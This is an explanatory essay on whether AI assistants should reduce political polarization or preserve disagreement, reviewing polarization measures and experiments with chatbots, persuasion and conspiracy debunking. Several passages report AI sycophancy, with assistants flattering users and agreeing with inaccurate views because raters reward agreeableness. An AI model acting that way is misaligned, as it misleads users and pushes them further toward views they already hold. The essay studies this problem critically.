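# Should AI assistants reduce polarization or preserve disagreement?

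## What polarization is and how an AI assistant can affect it

Political polarization is the division of a population into opposing camps. People may favour widely different policies, dislike those on the other side, or believe that the two sides have little in common, and each of these can occur without the others. People now bring political and moral disputes to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions and write text on request. Developers therefore have to decide how these programs should handle disagreement. They could build assistants to spread shared facts and reduce hostility between camps, or to leave disagreement alone or even protect it, on the ground that groups find their mistakes by arguing.

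### Three kinds of polarization, and sorting

Issue polarization is how far apart people's positions on a policy question are, especially between political camps. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the camps are, and this belief may be wrong.

Suppose two neighbours disagree about immigration but like each other. The first wants the government to admit far fewer people, and the second wants it to admit far more. They have argued about it for years, so each has a fair idea of what the other thinks, and each keeps the other's spare key. Then they stop talking and learn about each other's party mainly from television. Neither changes their view on immigration, but the first comes to believe that the second's party wants no border at all, and the second comes to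 believe that the first's party wants to expel everyone born abroad. They grow hostile and return the spare keys. Affective and perceived polarization have risen, while issue polarization has stayed the same.

National surveys show something similar. The American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, asks people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers then subtract each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) puts that gap at 22.64 degrees in 1978 and 40.87 in 2016. The gap widened because Americans grew colder toward the other party, not because they grew fonder of their own. Political scientists still dispute whether Americans also moved apart on policy. Some point out that the average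 ideological distance between ordinary Democrats and Republicans nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004. Others reply that the median citizen remains a centrist on most issues.

Much of that dispute is about partisan sorting, the process by which party membership comes to predict a person's views. *Affect, Not Ideology*, by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, describes the position of those who doubt that the public has moved apart, which is that sorting accounts for what little movement there has been. Suppose two parties each have 25 voters who support a carbon tax and 25 who oppose it. If 20 supporters move from the second party to the first and 20 opponents move the other way, support rises to 90 percent in the first party and falls to 10 percent in the second, even though no voter has changed their mind about the tax.

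According to the 2019 review, sorting probably also leads partisans to think both parties are more extreme than they are, and they misjudge their opponents more than their own side. The political scientist Lilliana Mason, whose work the review covers, found that people whose party and ideology line up became more hostile to the other party without necessarily changing their positions.

Depolarization is a fall in any of these kinds of polarization, so the word is vague unless we specify which kind. The cause of the fall also matters. For example, the thermometer gap shrank between 2012 and 2016 because partisans felt less warmly toward their own party, which few people would consider reconciliation.

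One experiment used a chatbot to separate the three kinds of polarization. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and write down their opinion. Each then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party lowered the thermometer gap by 5.29 points (the average before the conversations was 47.5). It also lowered the distance people perceived between the parties on the issue by 9.64 points (the average before was 49.5). Participants' own positions did not measurably change. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party narrowed the thermometer gap by 3.12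 points, but mostly because people felt colder toward their own side. Almost all of these differences had disappeared at a follow-up at least four weeks later.

### Productive disagreement

Disagreement is productive when it brings out evidence, arguments or interests a group would otherwise miss. Suppose a town committee is about to close a street to cars, and one member objects because she drives her father, who can hardly walk, to a clinic there. Even if she loses the vote, the committee has learned about an interest it had overlooked and can add a place to drop off patients. Disagreement can be productive even when it is rude, and people can politely trade slogans without learning anything.

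Kim and colleagues scored how civilly and substantively participants argued with a chatbot. Scores were highest among people whose chatbot came from the other party and disagreed with them. These people replied more closely to what the chatbot had written and developed their own points further, but their satisfaction was 0.71 points lower, on a five-point scale, than that of people whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them. This is only indirect evidence of productive disagreement, because the score measures how people argued and nobody checked whether they learned anything. Still, the conversations people liked best were not the ones in which they argued best, which is a concern because developers tune AI assistants partly to what people like.

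### What shapes an assistant's answers

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a network of adjustable numbers that engineers train on an enormous amount of text until it can predict the next piece of a text. At that stage, the model can continue a partisan rant as readily as an encyclopedia entry. Further training makes it answer questions helpfully, and two things steer that training.

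One is human ratings. People compare or score the model's answers, and engineers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other is a set of written principles. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the document around five values in October 2026. Under the revised document, models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One rule is directly relevant to political questions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for an answer from a particular viewpoint, but the model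 should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the equivalent for the Claude models. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training and treats it as the final authority over any other training or instruction Anthropic gives Claude, according to *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic also trains and tests Claude for even-handedness on political topics.

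The rule against guessing what a user would like to hear is a rule against sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) traces this tendency partly to human raters, who reward answers that seem agreeable, so that training reinforces agreement even with inaccurate views.

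Sycophancy could drive people apart even if the assistant had no political leaning. Suppose the two neighbours ask the same assistant about immigration, each in words that reveal their own view. The assistant gives one of them reasons for admitting fewer people and the other reasons for admitting more. A user who takes such answers at face value may conclude that the right choice lies even further in the direction they already favoured. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tests this possibility experimentally. The danger also depends on the user, because someone who knows that the assistant flatters everyone can discount its answers. An assistant with a fixed political slant would do a different kind of damage by pushing both neighbours the same way, which could leave the distance between them unchanged.

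### Four routes of influence

An assistant can affect disagreement by answering questions, arguing with a user, rewriting messages that people send each other, and drafting text for a group.

Answering questions is the most ordinary of these. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours reviewing a midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The program would not tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. This still leaves plenty of room for influence, because the program selects the facts to compare and how to handle a candidate who has published little on a subject. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily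 learning more about the world."

An assistant argues when it tries to change what the user believes, for instance by correcting a misconception. A chatbot is less persuasive to users who think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). An assistant that one party's supporters distrust may therefore correct misconceptions mainly among the other party's supporters.

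When someone asks an assistant to soften an angry message to a brother-in-law or write a reply to a stranger online, the result reaches a person who may never have used an assistant. The assistant can change the tone, the argument or both, and it can make one more moderate while making the other more extreme. Wang and colleagues found that comments in Reddit's largest political forum became further apart politically but less hostile after ChatGPT's release, though they could only estimate which comments people had written with AI help.

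In consensus drafting, the members of a divided group submit their opinions, and the AI writes a statement that as many of them as possible will endorse. The AI can influence the group through what it includes in the draft and what it leaves out. In the committee's case, a statement that everybody can sign may not mention the clinic at all.

### Why small effects may matter

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app has reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Many people use both, so the combined total is less than 2.2 billion. If the framing of an answer changed the mind of one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

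An AI assistant's influence depends on how consistent it is as well as how many people use it. Friends, teachers and newspapers influence people too, but they lean in many directions, so much of their influence cancels out. A few AI models answer a large share of questions, and if one of them has a slant, a preferred compromise or a tendency to flatter, it appears in every conversation where the subject comes up.

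Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that a two-point fall in the thermometer gap would undo about three years' growth in American partisan animosity. The most effective condition in their experiment reduced the gap by more than five points, but this came from one arranged conversation, and the effect did not last. To matter for a whole society, an assistant's influence would have to build up over repeated use, and a single-conversation experiment cannot show whether it does.

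People also ask assistants about politics less often than the user totals suggest. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8 percent were using them for information about that year's elections. Of that 8 percent, 71 percent had checked something they had heard elsewhere, and 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to vote. The survey question would miss someone who asks for help with a school essay on abortion or a reply to a relative about gun laws, so 8 percent probably underestimates how many people assistants could influence politically. The low figure is still a reason to be cautious about arguments that multiply a laboratory effect by a billion users.

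### The two positions

The case for reducing polarization starts from the harm that hostility does outside politics. In an experiment described by Iyengar and colleagues, people chose between two school students for a scholarship, a decision that involved no policy. About 80 percent of partisans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the other applicant had clearly better grades, partisans chose that applicant no more than 30 percent of the time. If part of such hostility rests on false beliefs about what the other side wants, then an assistant that corrects those beliefs reduces the harm without requiring anyone to give up a position. An assistant also can't avoid influencing its users, because every answer has a tone and a selection of facts. Training on human ratings already pushes both toward flattery, even if developers choose no aim.

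The case for preserving disagreement starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which side of a live dispute is right, including the companies that train the models. Groups find out by arguing, and people usually see a minority that later proves correct as a nuisance at first. An assistant that steers a large part of humanity toward calm agreement could quiet the critics of an error before others recognize it. Hostility can also have good reasons. People sometimes dislike the other camp because of what it is doing to them, and if they lose their anger, they may also lose the will to object. A position isn't true or fair just because it is halfway between two camps, and no electorate chose the companies that would be doing the steering.

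These positions are partly compatible, because someone can want less affective and perceived polarization and still want issue polarization left alone. The chatbot experiment suggests that the first two can fall, at least briefly, without people changing their views. It is harder to satisfy both positions when the kinds of polarization are linked, for example when reducing hostility also leads people to raise fewer objections, or when a factual correction counts almost entirely against one side. The two camps differ over which kinds of disagreement, if any, an assistant should reduce.

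## How to tell depolarization from a narrower range of opinion

Suppose everyone in a country talks with the same AI assistant, and their answers to a political survey then move closer together. They may have cleared up misunderstandings, or some of them may have dropped a view that was right. To find out which happened, researchers have to decide what to measure, and the usual measures often give conflicting results. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguished nine senses in which scholars use the word "polarization". For any two of them, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. In one sense, a population is more polarized when its members occupy fewer of the possible positions, so a country in which everyone agreed would be as polarized as possible.

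### What each measure captures and misses

In a hypothetical survey, ten people answer a policy question on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The five members of Party A answer 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the five members of Party B answer 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7.

Variance measures how spread out the whole population's answers are, regardless of camp. It is the average squared distance between each answer and the overall average. The overall average here is 4. Four people are three steps away from it and six are two steps away, so the variance is (4 × 9 + 6 × 4) ÷ 10 = 6.0.

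Variance can't show whether opinions form clusters. People spread evenly over all seven positions have a variance of 4, and so do people split equally between 2 and 6. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, therefore also used kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and approaches −2 as a population splits into two equal clusters. For the ten people it is about −1.8.

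Mean distance from the midpoint uses the middle of the scale in place of the average answer. For the ten people it is 2.4. It measures extremity, so it can be high even when nobody disagrees. If all ten people answered 7, their mean distance would be 3 and their variance would be zero. The measure also depends on what the question writer put in the middle of the scale.

The gap between party averages is the simplest measure of issue polarization. In the example, Party A averages 1.6 and Party B averages 6.4, so the gap is 4.8. This measure leaves out disagreement within each party, but researchers can capture it by splitting the variance. Of the total variance of 6.0, 5.76 comes from the difference between the party averages and 0.24 from differences within the parties, so 96 percent of the disagreement is between the parties.

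These measures also cover only one issue at a time. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a country where everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses the side by flipping a coin. Variance would be at its maximum on each issue, yet two people who agreed about abortion would have an even chance of disagreeing about crime, so lasting camps could not form. DiMaggio and colleagues expected gridlock there rather than civil strife. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, measured how strongly people's views on different issues correlate. They found that the variance of Americans' attitudes had not grown in two or three decades, but the electorate had become more partisan.

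The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that combines the distance between groups with the size of each group:

polarization = sum over all groups i and j of share_i^(1+a) × share_j × distance between i and j

A group's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. Esteban and Ray let the researcher choose any value of a above 0, up to about 1.6. If a were 0, the index would be the average distance between two people picked at random. A higher a gives more weight to people in large groups, on the assumption that people feel more strongly about a conflict when many others are on their side.

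The choice of a can reverse a comparison. One population might be split equally between 2 and 6, and another equally among 1, 3, 5 and 7. With a at 0, the two-camp population scores 2.0 and the four-camp population scores 2.5. With a at 1, they score 1.0 and about 0.6, so the two-camp population is now the more polarized. The score also depends on how people are grouped. With a at 1, the ten people score 1.2 if they are grouped by party and about 0.7 if they are grouped by answer, in which case party membership doesn't affect the score.

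The feeling-thermometer gap doesn't measure opinions, or how people would treat the other party's voters. Someone may rate the other party coldly because of its leaders and still get along with its voters.

The perceived gap between the parties is informative only when compared with the true gap. If the ten people think the parties are 5.8 points apart when the true gap is 4.8, an assistant that lowers their estimate to 4.8 corrects their mistake. Lowering it to 2 would reduce perceived polarization further but make their estimate less accurate than it was at the start.

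### Four ways to lower a score

Suppose each of the ten people rates their own party at 70 on the thermometer and the other party at 20. Their scores could then fall in several ways.

Everyone could move one step toward 4, perhaps after talking with a persuasive chatbot. They could instead all keep their opinions but raise their rating of the other party from 20 to 40. Or partisan sorting could reverse, with two members of each party switching parties without changing their minds, so that Party A holds 1, 2, 2, 6 and 7 and Party B holds 1, 2, 6, 6 and 7.

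Finally, suppose people had to answer a factual question about how many of a town's seven wells are polluted. The right answer is 2, but everyone settles on 4. The table assumes that feelings change only in the case where people warm to the other party.

| Measure | Start | One step toward 4 | Warmer feelings | Mixed parties | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 6.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
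| Mean distance from 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Gap between party averages | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Esteban–Ray index for parties (a = 1) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average variance within parties | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5.84 | 0 |
| Thermometer gap | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

The shared error gets the best possible score on every measure of distance between opinions, but nobody should want it. Three of the ten people had the right answer before, and now none do. Checking average accuracy wouldn't reveal this loss either, because the average error falls from 2.4 wells to 2. The people who had answered 6 or 7 improved by more than the others got worse.

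Warmer feelings are the easiest result to welcome, since nobody has given up a view. Parties whose members hold a mix of views also have much in their favor. DiMaggio and colleagues argue that disagreement inside a group makes conflict between groups less likely, because nobody can claim to speak for the whole group. But people would have to change parties to create that mix, and few would want an AI assistant to encourage that.

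You can't tell from the numbers whether the step toward 4 is an improvement. Party A's members may have learned that the policy costs less than they feared, and Party B's members that it achieves less than they hoped. Or all ten people may have given in to a fluent chatbot and learned nothing. A developer who wants less hostility should therefore try to narrow the thermometer gap, and should find out why variance fell before calling the fall a success.

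### What published studies count as depolarization

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, instructed a chatbot to persuade people to choose the middle option on a seven-point scale. In an experiment on American support for Ukraine, option 1 was to stop all support, option 7 was to do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win, and option 4 was to keep the current level. The "unpolarized" opinion was therefore whatever the government was already doing. If the government had doubled its aid the week before, a person who wanted the old amount would have counted as polarized without changing their mind. In a second experiment, on whether to reduce immigration, option 4 was "In between", which isn't a policy.

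Walter defends the midpoint on the grounds that people stop agreeing on the value of depolarization once someone names a particular position, and that the centre is at least a natural reference point. The midpoint was also the most popular answer before Walter excluded the people who chose it, so the experiments can't show whether the chatbot would have unsettled people already in the middle.

Walter committed in advance to two further measures for the Ukraine experiment, the gap between liberals and conservatives and the shape of the whole distribution of opinion. All three measures pointed to depolarization, so the finding doesn't depend on one formula. But none of them would distinguish well-informed moderation from a shared error.

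*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measured depolarization by the gap between people who initially leaned in opposite directions, without using a midpoint. Participants first said which way they were leaning on a decision, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and then made a final choice. The gap was the difference between the two groups' average final choices. The researchers counted it as depolarization if this gap was smaller among people who had talked with a chatbot than among people who had not.

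This directly tests whether a flattering chatbot pushes people further the way they were already going. It doesn't measure the spread of opinion across the population, and the paper notes that the gap between leanings and the spread can move in opposite directions when most people lean the same way. Suppose nine people lean toward a policy and would choose 5, while one leans against it and would choose 1. After a conversation, three of the nine drop to 3. The gap between the leanings falls from 4 to about 3.3, but the variance rises from 1.44 to 1.8 because the nine no longer agree. Most of the decisions weren't political, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that Democrats and Republicans have moved closer.

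Wang and colleagues inferred polarization from the wording of Reddit comments because they had no survey answers. They gave each comment a political slant between −1 (liberal) and +1 (conservative), based on how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used the same phrases in 2021. For example, "gun violence" was more common among Democrats and "gas prices" among Republicans. This method can score millions of comments, but it doesn't distinguish what people talk about from what they want. Someone who complains about gas prices scores as more conservative, whatever they think the government should do about them. The scores agreed in direction with those of seven machine-learning models, but only modestly.

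To measure affective polarization, they scored how likely readers were to find a comment toxic and how close its language was to the word "hate". Both scores measure tone, but a polite comment can hide contempt, and an insult may be aimed at the writer's own party. DiMaggio and colleagues had warned against treating incivility as polarization, since the way people express a disagreement doesn't show how far apart they are.

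Wang and colleagues find rising ideological polarization, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* finds depolarization. Both could be right because the studies measure different things. Political phrases on a forum could become more partisan while people's private decisions move closer together.

### A fuller test

To tell depolarization from mere uniformity, researchers would have to record more than people's final positions on a scale. If a dispute is partly about facts, they should measure accuracy first. They can ask factual questions separately from questions about what the government should do, and check both the average error and how many people have the right answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measured errors on tasks with correct answers and found that errors fell after conversations with the ordinary chatbot. This helps rule out that the chatbot had merely confused people, since random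 answers can also shrink the gap between groups.

On questions of preference, the same experiment used people's certainty that they had chosen well as a sign of better decisions. Certainty is much weaker evidence. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic raised certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

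Researchers should also ask people to list the best arguments they know on each side, and count the different arguments both per person and across the group. Suppose ten people can each give two arguments before they use an assistant, with twelve different arguments among them. Afterward each person can give four, but everyone gives the same four, so the group's total has fallen from twelve to four even though each person is better informed.

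Measuring variance within each camp can also reveal a loss of disagreement. If every member of Party A moved to 1.6 and every member of Party B to 6.4, the party gap would still be 4.8, but neither party would have any internal dissent. Bramson and colleagues treat such unanimity as a form of polarization in itself, because members of a group with varied views are more likely to find common ground with outsiders.

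People can also keep an opinion but stop voicing it. DiMaggio and colleagues point to the "spiral of silence", the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people keep quiet around those they expect to disagree with them. A private survey would miss this, so researchers could put participants in a discussion where most people hold the opposite view and see whether they speak up. Walter tried a related behavioural measure by letting participants copy a message to their representative in Congress, but too few did so for a useful comparison.

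People may remember what a chatbot recommended and repeat it to please the researcher, so it matters whether an effect lasts. Walter guarded against this with a disguised follow-up survey about a month later. It came from a different researcher account, looked different and included unrelated questions. About 70 percent of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Such a follow-up should measure knowledge and dissent as well as opinions.

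All of this requires a control group without AI, but Walter's control group in the Ukraine experiment talked with a chatbot instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their view. This kept the amount of discussion equal, but a difference between the groups could then come partly from the control chatbot hardening opinions. The gap between liberals and conservatives didn't change in the control group, so this was probably not a large problem.

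The immigration experiment is harder to interpret because every group received some form of persuasion. When researchers select people whose views are away from the centre and ask them the same question twice, some will give a more central answer the second time by chance. Without an untreated group, it is hard to tell how much of the movement was due to chance.

### Why single-user tests cannot show effects on a population

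Polarization is a property of a group, so the effect of one person's change of opinion depends on where the others stand. A move from 6 to 5 raises the variance if everyone else is at 6, but lowers it if the others are spread evenly along the scale.

Who uses the assistant therefore matters as much as what it does to each user. Suppose only Party A's members talk with a chatbot that moves people one step toward 4. Each of them becomes more moderate, and the party gap falls from 4.8 to 3.8. But the population's average opinion rises from 4.0 to 4.5, toward the other party, which has not moved. An experiment that recruited equal numbers from both parties would show both moderating equally and would not reveal this shift.

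People also influence one another. Someone who learns an argument from an assistant may repeat it to friends, and a softened message may get a softer reply. Researchers deliberately exclude this influence from single-user experiments because it would blur the difference between people who talked with the chatbot and people who did not. Outside the laboratory, this influence could be a large part of the total effect. Wang and colleagues found that even comments they classified as human-written became more civil after ChatGPT's release, which may mean that the tone spread to people who weren't using it. They could detect this because they studied a whole forum, but they couldn't control who used AI or rule out every other cause.

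When many people use the same model, they may also all make the same mistake, which leaves no one to correct it. If they used several chatbots that each gave a different mistaken argument, they could correct each other. An experiment may not detect this difference, because the average user is equally misinformed in both cases.

To measure such effects, researchers would have to randomly assign whole communities, such as towns or student dormitories, to receive an assistant or not. They would then survey everyone in each community, including people who never used the assistant, and follow them long enough for arguments to spread. Since the comparison would be between communities, a study with thousands of users in four towns would have only four cases.

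## The argument for shared facts and less hostility

The argument for using AI assistants to reduce polarization goes like this:

1. Citizens need some agreed facts to bargain with one another and to hold leaders to account.
2. Hostility toward opponents, and false beliefs about them, damage cooperation.
3. Assistants can correct factual errors and false beliefs about opponents cheaply.
4. They can do this without changing anyone's values.
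5. So assistants should do it.

### Which facts people need to share

Suppose two members of a town council are negotiating a budget. One wants a bigger library and the other wants lower taxes. If both accept the treasurer's estimate of next year's revenue, they can compromise on a smaller library extension and a smaller tax cut. If one expects a surplus of $2 million and the other a deficit of $1 million, they can't agree on which deals the town can afford. Voters also need facts to hold leaders to account. A voter who wants to punish a mayor for rising crime has to know whether crime rose.

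Agreeing on facts doesn't mean agreeing on policy. Two people may accept that a dam would power a city and flood a village, yet disagree about building it because one lives in the village. Shared facts can even intensify the conflict, since neither person can still put the disagreement down to a misunderstanding. An assistant that helped people agree on facts might therefore leave issue polarization unchanged, or increase it.

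People also don't need to agree on every fact. Council members who disagree about whether a new bus line will attract riders can run it for a year and close it if fewer than 500 people a day use it. But this works only if both sides accept the count. Bargaining therefore depends most on agreement about records and measurements, such as budgets, crime figures and election results. Americans often lack that agreement. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) cites polls in which 42 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said that the last presidential election their party lost was illegitimate.

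### Whether hostility damages democracy

Hostility does harm in private life, as when partisans in the scholarship experiment passed over better students from the other party. Many political scientists suspect that it also leads people to tolerate leaders who break democratic rules. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) found support for this in national surveys. Partisans with strong feelings tended to oppose constitutional limits on power when their own party governed and to favour them when it did not. But surveys can't show that dislike was the cause, because strong party loyalty could produce both the dislike and the double standard.

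Experiments can test whether reducing hostility improves democratic attitudes. In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022) tested three exercises on 8,385 people. One asked participants to think of a friend from the other party, and another corrected their exaggerated ideas of how extreme that party's supporters were. The exercises reduced affective polarization, but participants remained as willing as before to vote for undemocratic candidates, sacrifice democratic principles and support political violence.

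*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports a similar result from five experiments with 12,341 people. The experiments reduced hostility mainly through games in which participants exchanged money with someone from the other party. The reduction was equivalent to reversing about three decades of growth in affective polarization, but it had no detectable effect on support for democratic norms or on how people judged their own representatives in Congress. Broockman and colleagues think that feelings about opponents govern how people treat them in person, but that people judge politicians by other things, such as ideology and performance.

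The largest test is the 2024 megastudy, an experiment that compares many treatments at once. Voelkel and colleagues invited academics and activists to submit ideas, received 252, and chose 25 with the help of an expert panel. They randomly assigned 32,059 American partisans to one of the treatments or to a control group. To measure animosity, they combined the feeling thermometer with the share of 50 cents that participants gave to a stranger from the other party. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5 points out of 100. The most effective treatment, a video of British people who bonded despite their political disagreements, reduced animosity by 10.5 points.

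The other outcomes were harder to change. The correlations in the last column of the table show whether the treatments that reduced animosity most also reduced the other outcome most. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Outcome | Treatments that reduced it (of 25) | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|---|
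| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 | −0.02 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 6 | 0.56 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 6 | 0.60 |
| Distrust of people in general | 11 | 0.73 |
| Avoidance of the other party's supporters | 12 | 0.71 |
| Biased evaluation of political facts | 5 | 0.45 |

Academics who study polarization had predicted a correlation of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence. With only 25 treatments, the correlations are imprecise, and the true value for undemocratic practices could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Still, some treatments clearly moved animosity and support for undemocratic practices in opposite directions. One message told participants that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It reduced animosity by 10.2 points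 but increased support for undemocratic practices.

Correcting a false belief about opponents reduced support for undemocratic practices the most, by 5.8 points. Participants guessed how many of the other party's supporters favoured undemocratic actions, and then saw survey results showing that few did. This probably worked because someone who expects the other party to cheat has a reason to cheat first. A chatbot that corrected beliefs about policy positions, by showing participants how far apart the parties really were, reduced animosity by 3.3 points but had no significant effect on support for undemocratic practices. The effect of a correction therefore depends on which belief it corrects, and this may also explain why the correction in the 2022 experiments didn't improve democratic attitudes.

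Researchers who still think hostility is dangerous can point to the correlation of 0.56 for undemocratic candidates. Citizens check a leader's abuses mainly by voting, so support for such candidates may be the outcome that matters most. The four treatments that reduced animosity most all reduced this support too. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have missed this link because they changed people's feelings too little.

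Another reply is that the United States may be unusual. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a 2026 experiment in nine democracies. The political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and his colleagues asked people to list things they had in common with supporters of their least-liked party. In Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, participants felt warmer toward those supporters and became less willing to discriminate against them. They also became more supportive of democratic rights or compromise. These attitudes didn't improve in the United States. Berntzen argues that American hostility may be too high for a short exercise to reduce. If so, the American result doesn't show that the hostility is harmless.

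Berntzen concludes that too much polarization is dangerous, but the evidence for this comes mostly from those four countries. In Italy, feelings became warmer but several democratic attitudes got worse, and in Brazil, France and Spain the exercise didn't make feelings warmer.

All of these experiments were also brief. Two weeks after the megastudy, the treatments that worked retained on average 32 percent of their effect on animosity and 7 percent of their effect on support for undemocratic practices. If hostility damages democracy by shaping people's friendships and loyalties over many years, a ten-minute exercise would neither reveal nor undo the damage. Voelkel and colleagues expect that lasting change would take repeated exposure, for example through schools or social media feeds. An assistant that people use every day could also provide that exposure, but the megastudy didn't test this.

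### Whether assistants can correct false beliefs cheaply

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory using evidence that addressed each person's reasons. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

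The journal *Science*, which published the paper, warned readers about its data in 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published dataset contained extra rows from a coding error and that the analysis had not screened participants the way the paper described. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and still found that belief fell by about 20 percent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

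To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers. The ordinary conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was similar when the researchers:

- told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points)
- presented the conversation as a debate (11.9)
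- instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade (11.6)
- told it to be brief, which halved the length of its replies (13.8)

When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the reduction was only 3.8 points. It relied instead on stories and emotional appeals, such as asking participants to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the original effect, so warmth or length may still matter somewhat. Removing the facts also removed the sources and most of the reasoning, so it isn't clear which of these mattered most. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on people believing they're talking with an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 955 people, found similar reductions when participants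 believed they were talking with a human expert. The AI's advantage may simply be that it can produce relevant evidence about almost any theory a person names.

A single message can also reduce belief. In a second experiment with 903 believers, Costello and colleagues found that a full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and a single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced it by 11.8, compared with 1.4 in the control group. An assistant's answer to an everyday question is also a single message, so an assistant could achieve much of the effect without drawing anyone into an argument, provided that users explain what they believe and why.

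These corrections often leave people unconvinced. After the full conversation, only 23 percent of those who had leaned toward believing their theory ended up leaning against it. People who distrusted AI changed their minds less, as did those who had found earlier counterarguments weak. In the first experiment, participants who weren't persuaded complained about bias and thin evidence.

Recent events are a harder test because little evidence is available. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot reduced these beliefs too, although it sometimes said there was not enough information to draw a conclusion.

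AI can also warn people about a rumour before they hear it. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 American election. Some first read an AI-written article explaining why a rumour was false, for instance one about voter fraud or hacked elections. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale without the warning and fell slightly with it. Overall, the warning lowered confidence by 0.55 points, and this effect was smaller a week later.

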